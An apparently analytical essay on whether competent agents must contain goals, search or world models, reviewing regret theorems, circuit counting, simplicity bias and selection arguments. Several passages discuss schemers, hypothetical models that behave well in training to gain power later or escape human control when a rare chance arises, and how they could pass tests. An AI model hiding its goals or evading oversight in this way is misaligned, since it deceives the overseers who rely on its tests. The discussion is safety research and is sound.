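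The network was so small that the researchers could check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 that worked perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also tried a stricter method, which starts from a formula and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the formula. The researchers tested only two formulas, but both had perfect matches, 159 in total. So even interventions, which provide the best evidence of planning in the Sokoban networks, did not single out one algorithm here.

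As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which is some support for the idea that broader competence leaves fewer possible mechanisms. But none of the networks in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation.

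Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, and that an explanation can be useful without being unique. But the value of a theorem depends heavily on how it defines "contains search". If the phrase means only that some part of the network can be interpreted as searching, there may be so many interpretations that nearly every network qualifies. The theorem would then be true but uninformative. It would also be hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that no part of the proposed counterexample can be interpreted as searching.

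### How much a small regret allows

The skull networks have identical outputs. A theorem about approximately good performance must also cover systems whose outputs differ, provided they don't make too many mistakes. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 two-way choices, each with a margin of 0.4, so that the right choice succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. By Nayebi's formula, each wrong choice has a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. An average regret of 0.05 means a total of 50 over the 1,000 tests, which leaves room for

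50 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 56 wrong choices.

With larger margins the number is slightly smaller, but it never falls below 50.

Only one set of 1,000 answers is perfect, but about 3 × 10^92 sets contain at most 56 mistakes. The mistakes can follow any rule. One agent might fail whenever a door is red. Another might use a simple rule that works in 944 cases and fails in the 56 that need planning. A third might plan every time but pursue a different goal in those 56 cases. A necessity theorem would have to show that all three contain the same structure.

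Rare cases may also matter most. Suppose five of the 1,000 tests involve a person lying injured in the corridor. Getting all five wrong adds at most 0.005 to a robot's average regret, so the robot can still easily pass. A system that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to escape human control could pass for the same reason.

Testers can give rare cases more weight. If half of the tests were emergencies, an average regret of 0.05 would limit mistakes to about 11% of the emergencies. A limit on each test is stricter. If regret had to stay below 0.05 on all 1,000 tests, an agent that never randomises could make no mistakes. But both methods only cover situations that the testers thought to include, and a limit on every test is hard to check when there are too many possible tests to run.

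### Ignoring differences in notation

Some differences between mechanisms matter no more than whether one writes "left" or "L". A theorem could ignore them by proving structure only *up to recoding*. Nayebi has proved such a theorem. Suppose that two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, that the tests can detect every difference that matters to a clear bet, and that each agent's memory is *minimal*, meaning that it is in different states only after histories that call for different clear bets. Then one can translate either agent's memory states into the other's without losing anything.

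For example, one robot might use L or R to record which side of the corridor its charger is on, while another uses 0 or 1. Low regret requires each memory to distinguish histories that call for opposite bets, and minimality prevents it from distinguishing any others. The two memories must therefore sort histories into the same groups, and can differ only in how they label them.

This proof relies on minimality as well as competence, and competence doesn't guarantee minimality. A third robot might remember the day of the week as well as the charger's side. An observer could translate its memory into L or R, but could not recover the day from the other robots' memories. The third robot bets as well as the others, so low regret doesn't rule out storing the day. Trained networks probably also store a lot of information they don't need.

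Treating all reversible recodings as equivalent also ignores too much. The single number that recorded both the charger's side and the parcel's fragility can be converted into two separate records and back. A theorem that treats the two forms as equivalent therefore can't show that a robot keeps the two facts separate, or that search is an isolated component.

A theorem might therefore allow only some recodings. Researchers often assume that concepts in language models correspond to directions in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

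*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to change the numbers inside a model without changing its outputs. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a list of numbers for the context by a list for the token, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If the lists are (2, 1) and (3, 4), the score is 6 + 4 = 10. Doubling the first entry for every context and halving it for every token gives (4, 1) and (1.5, 4). The score is still 10, and all other scores also stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions.

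If a theorem considers only models of this form, behaviour can reveal something about their internals. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, if several models give exactly the same probabilities, then certain linear properties hold in all of them or in none. Researchers would still have to look inside one of the models to find out which. The theorem also doesn't apply to two models that are merely both competent, because they don't give exactly the same probabilities. And the properties it covers, such as a direction that stands for a concept, are much simpler than a search process.

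### Limiting the computation

A theorem could exclude both Flint's algorithm and unfolded networks by limiting computing resources, but it would need to limit both time and size. Flint's algorithm is slower than an ordinary planner but uses less memory, while an unfolded network has more layers to store than the original but takes no more steps to run. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of an agent must separate its modelling from its planning.

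The opposite may be true, at least for some tasks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes Beren Millidge's argument that keeping goals fully separate from the machinery that achieves them is inefficient. A system that is ready for any goal has to learn and retain information that its current goal doesn't require, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. For example, a robot that only ever returns to its charger can store which direction to take at each junction instead of a full map.

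As with the locked doors, the comparison between arrows and a map changes when the tasks vary. In a building with 100 junctions and 100 possible destinations, the robot would need 10,000 arrows, one for each pair of junction and destination, while a map might list only a few hundred corridors. A tight limit on size could therefore rule out the arrows, but it would not distinguish between the two skull networks.

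### Most of the mechanisms that training finds

A less ambitious theorem might show that nearly all the well-performing networks that training produces have the structure, rather than every possible well-performing network. The unusual constructions would then be a problem only if training tended to produce them. This would be a selection theorem instead of a necessity theorem, and its proof would need an account of which mechanisms training favours.

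People often use counting arguments to predict which of several equally performing mechanisms training will produce. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers such an argument about *schemers*, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves all of them, whereas other models need a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. In that sense there are more schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight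 unless something about training prevents it.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit those 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, yet trained networks do generalise.

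Networks that do well on their training examples but generalise badly do exist, but ordinary training somehow avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that had nearly perfect scores in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. Many of these networks had weights close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%.

A likely explanation is that more parameter settings produce some functions than others. Suppose a network has ten dials with 100 positions each. One mechanism needs three particular dials to each be in one exact position, and another needs five. A random setting is then 10,000 times as likely to produce the first mechanism as the second. The first is also simpler, in that it takes less information to specify. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple solutions, and the *volume hypothesis* attributes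 it to the larger share of parameter space that simple solutions occupy.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure these volumes by moving a trained network's parameters in random directions and recording how far they can move before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. They estimate that the chance of producing Pythia 31M, a small language model, by picking its parameters at random is 1 in 10^360,000,000. As the hypothesis predicts, networks that had memorised their training examples and generalised badly occupied smaller volumes than ones that generalised well. Scherlis and Belrose also cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew random parameters until a network fitted the training examples. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

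*Singular learning theory*, which Watanabe developed, describes how such volumes shrink as the demands on a network become stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of parameter settings around a solution whose loss, or error, is at most c above the minimum. For small c,

V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ,

where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings within c of the minimum form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², then y can take any value in its range. The settings form a strip of width 2√c, and λ is 1/2. Reducing c to a hundredth of its value shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip to only a tenth. Solutions with a lower coefficient therefore keep more of their volume.

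For a Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains the data, n examples correspond to a c of about 1/n. The weight of a solution is then roughly proportional to n^−λ. If two solutions have equal loss but λ is 40 for the first and 42 for the second, then after a thousand examples the first has about a million times the weight of the second. A theorem about "most mechanisms" would need this kind of calculation. But gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample parameters as one would. They defend the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to its volume.

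Weighting by simplicity explains why networks generalise, but it doesn't settle the dispute about schemers. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the corrected argument still works, because specifying "some goal or other" takes less information than specifying helpfulness. If almost any long-term goal leads a capable schemer to behave well in training, then training can't favour the intended one. Another reader asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the probabilities, and pointed to the agent that ran past the coin in Langosco's experiment. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

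Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident. Their parody shows that unweighted counting is unreliable, but that alone is not a good reason to think scheming is unlikely. They also offer some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Those reasons depend on how networks represent goals and plans, which a structure theorem would have to establish.

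The evidence about mechanisms is mixed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that networks in at least seven studies of modular addition arranged their numbers in a circle, which suggests that training can reliably favour one kind of structure. But in the skull example, gradient descent produced the patchwork, even though the bred network looks simpler to a person, with only 24 distinct patterns across all its neurons. Either the patchwork occupies more of the parameter space or gradient descent doesn't follow volume closely in this case. In both cases, how simple a mechanism looks to people is a poor guide to whether training will find it.

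The probabilities must also refer to networks that perform well, not to everything that training produces. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a schemer, every schemer passes the developers' tests, and only one in 1,000 of the other networks passes. Schemers are then rare among trained networks but make up about half of the networks that pass.

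## What would count as progress

Because many mechanisms can perform equally well, someone could easily prove a theorem about agents that is correct but reveals little about trained models. Wentworth anticipated this in 2022, when he explained what he would accept as a solution to the problem behind Kwa's prize. He left the choice of mathematical framework open but set some conditions it had to meet.

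### Wentworth's conditions

The strictest condition is that showing behavioural equivalence does not count as progress, which rules out the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. The later predictive-model theorems would count as little progress on structure, since they also hold for lookup tables.

The framework must also be rich enough to describe the everyday world. Wentworth doesn't mind if it ignores quantum mechanics, but he would reject a theorem that assumes the agent can observe everything. This requirement rules out the setting of the original theorem by Richens and colleagues, but not the setting in which Nayebi proves results about memory.

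Finally, the framework must be able to describe a neural network or an organism without the description growing exponentially with the system's size. A network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could use a theory that needs a separate entry for each state. A theory that describes the neurons and their connections would have to list at most 90,000 connections.

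### Whether disproof should be harder than proof

By Wentworth's standard, a proof can use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. He wouldn't accept a disproof that treats agents as arbitrary programs and cites Rice's theorem, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, except when the property is trivial. His example of a negative result that does generalise is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved it for one formal system, but the argument carries over to any other that can express enough arithmetic.

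This asymmetry is reasonable for the conjecture as a whole, which is that *some* sensible way of making the idea precise is true. Proving one good version is therefore enough, while a refutation has to cover every version. However, defenders can answer each counterexample by adding a condition. This is sometimes legitimate, as with robustness, which Wentworth had meant to include from the start. But with too many added conditions, the theorem might cover only systems that were obviously agents already.

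A developer might use a particular theorem to argue that a model must contain a separate goal because it passed certain tests. One network that passes the same tests without such a goal would refute that argument, even if some other version of the theorem is true.

Altair thinks a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. This is compatible with Wentworth's higher bar, because Altair is talking about how much people would learn, which depends on the kind of disproof. An appeal to Rice's theorem would teach us little about trained models. We would learn more from a short, fast program that does well in varied environments without goals or search, because it would show that performance is an unreliable sign of either.

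### Tests for a proposed theorem

Anyone who proposes a theorem about mechanisms should first test it on the systems that earlier attempts failed on: the constant policy, the lookup table and the rearranged mechanism, such as Flint's planner without a stored model. The theorem is false if any of these systems performs well enough without the predicted structure, and uninformative if they all have it.

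Testers must also be able to check whether a system meets the performance condition. They can estimate an average by sampling. With 10,000 randomly chosen tests, the observed success rate will usually be within one percentage point of the true average. But no sample can establish that a system does well on *every* goal.

Regret is harder to measure than success, because it depends on the best achievable chance of success. When the sticking door has a threshold of 14 openings in 50 pushes, even a perfect robot succeeds only 55% of the time. A tester who doesn't know how the door behaves can't tell whether a robot with that success rate is perfect or mediocre. The proof of the earlier theorem about causal models assumes unlimited exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists a related open problem, which is how many experiments a tester needs when each one reveals only a single sampled action.

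A theorem's error bound should also be better than a guess. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Someone who knows nothing about the environment can guess zero for every transition and have an average error of 0.05. Nayebi's bound on the average error is always larger than the average regret, so for an agent with a regret of 0.05, it guarantees nothing better than this guess. With 1,000 states, the regret would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to beat guessing zero. Richens and colleagues reached an average error of 0.031 with 20 states, which is a real but modest improvement on the guess.

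The bound for agents that meet a regret limit on every goal is more useful. For a transition with probability 0.05, a regret limit of 0.1 and a depth of 1,001, the error is at most about 0.01. However, testers can't verify by sampling that an agent meets the limit on every goal. Lu and colleagues need good performance only on goals that isolate one transition, but their bound loosens quickly as regret rises. In the earlier example, it goes from about 0.03 at a regret of 0.1 to 0.44 at a regret of 0.4.

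A theorem's conclusion should name something that an investigator could find in a network. Nayebi's memory theorem does this in a small way, because an investigator can check whether a network's internal state differs after two histories. A theorem about goals should also distinguish a persistent goal from an instruction. One way to check is to apply it to an imagined system whose only aim is to follow its current instruction. If the theorem implies that this system has a goal, that goal may just be the instruction.

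| Test | Predictive-model theorems | Coherence theorems | Altair's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the constant policy | Yes, if the right answers vary | No | Yes, if the environments vary enough |
| Excludes the lookup table | No | No | Yes, if there are enough different histories |
| Excludes the rearranged mechanism | No | No | Not by limiting length alone |
| Has a measurable performance condition | Yes for average regret, no for regret on every goal | Only after the tester decides what counts as an outcome | Not yet defined |
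| Is informative at realistic error rates | Sometimes | No, the axioms are exact | Not yet defined |
| Names something to find in a network | Only the memory theorem | No | Yes, once someone defines structure |
| Separates a persistent goal from an instruction | No | No | Not as stated |

The template does well on some tests partly because nobody has filled in its definitions. A precise version could turn out to be false.

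### Smaller results that would help

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* recommends first trying to prove or disprove much simpler versions of the problem. One option is to restrict the class of networks. Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose function determines their weights, apart from a limited kind of recoding at each neuron. Suppose such a network takes 12 numbers, one for each hour on a clock face, and rotating them by any number of hours leaves its output unchanged. Then each neuron's weights must form a wave that repeats a whole number of times around the clock.

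This is a necessity theorem about a mechanism, but much of its strength comes from assuming that the function determines the weights. The two skull networks show that this assumption can fail badly. The theorem also requires exact symmetry, so it doesn't yet cover a network that is only approximately right. To prove a comparable theorem about search, researchers might start with networks like the Sokoban agents, in which information spreads from square to square, and try to show that any such network of limited size must build and reject partial routes.

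A theorem about what training is likely to find would also count as progress. Networks that learn modular addition use different sets of waves depending on their random starting weights. Levine's open problem is to calculate the probability of each set from the network's width and the strength of the penalty on large weights, for a broader family of such tasks. Researchers already have data to check an answer against. A solution would provide no evidence about goals, but it would be a working example of the formal counting argument that Altair hopes to develop.

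*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) and *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyse the training of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and prove that they learn to search. Such proofs can explain how search arises in a particular training set-up, but they don't rule out a different transformer that does the same task without searching. To apply such a proof to the agent structure problem, we would also need to know whether the network searches internally before it answers or explores a graph one output at a time.

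In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth expects the key results to concern optima that are *broad* and *robust*, meaning that small changes to the parameters and the environment, respectively, do little harm. He suggests modularity as an intermediate target. If theorists could show that training favours separate modules, they could then ask whether goals and planning end up in different ones. Simulations provide some evidence that selection can favour modules, since simulated systems evolved to be modular when their goals varied in a modular way.

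One of Wentworth's mathematical arguments, however, seems to point the wrong way. He argues that an optimum is broadest when its parameters interact little. Suppose a network's loss is x² + y² + 2kxy, where k is the strength of the interaction between its two parameters. The settings with a loss of at most c then cover an area of

πc / √(1 − k²).

Without interaction, this region is a disc of area πc. With k = 0.8, it is an ellipse 1.67 times as large, so the interaction makes the optimum broader. Wentworth's other main argument doesn't have this problem. If many parameters affect only the inside of a module, they can change without affecting what the module passes to the rest of the system, so many settings work equally well.

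A good counterexample would also be progress. It would have to be about as short and fast as the best planner for the same tasks, perform about as well in varied environments, and not plan. The hardest part is showing that it doesn't plan, because researchers who find no planning in a trained network may simply have missed it. A program written by hand would be more convincing because anyone can inspect every step, as with the remainder program.

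Finally, interpretability researchers could look for the structure that a theorem predicts. For example, to apply Nayebi's memory theorem to the robot that passed one of two signs, they could swap its memory states after the two histories and see whether its bets change. If the bets stay the same, the researchers have probably missed a way that the history affects the decision, and the theorem still holds. With a theorem about goals or search, they should also examine networks that fail the performance condition. If the structure is just as common in those networks, competence probably doesn't produce it.

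Richens and colleagues point out two ways such experiments can mislead. When researchers train a probe to find a model in a network, some of the model may be in the probe instead. And if they design a test on the assumption that a system will respond consistently to edits of its model, they come close to assuming that the system has a model.

### What knowledge of structure would add

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour without looking inside it. They assume the system knows the effects of its decisions in its training environment, and that it always makes the decision its internal model rates best. Even under these assumptions, its behaviour in training may not reveal what it will do when the environment changes.

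Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. B works for all of these patients and A for half of them. The AI then has to treat people whose blood pressure a second drug holds at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI's model could make almost any prediction about them. In one model that fits all the data, B would work for 80% of patients overall and A for 20%. In another, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The AI will choose B with the first model and A with the second, and an observer can't tell which it has.

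Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Let s be the share of training patients with the relevant blood pressure. In the worst case for B, it fails for everyone else while A always works for them. B's expected success rate minus A's is then

s − (s/2 + 1 − s) = 1.5s − 1.

At s = 0.4 this is −0.4, so the AI might still choose A. The observer can rule out A only if s is above two thirds. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out either treatment, whatever happened in training.

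Prediction is even harder when the AI may have learned to pursue a proxy for recovery instead of recovery itself. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the AI's behaviour again rules out nothing. If the AI counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the guaranteed minimum for B's advantage over A is −0.64 instead of −0.4.

An investigator who could find the AI's model and read its predictions for the other 60% of patients would know which treatment it will choose, assuming its goal really is recovery. If the investigator could also find the goal, that assumption would be unnecessary. Partial knowledge helps too. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing certain hidden common causes are absent narrows the range of possible choices.

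But all these predictions assume that the AI uses a model to choose the decision with the highest expected utility. A system of stored reflexes could behave identically in training and then do something that neither model predicts. So a necessity theorem about search or utilities could be useful even before anyone finds either in a network, because observers would know when they can rely on that assumption.
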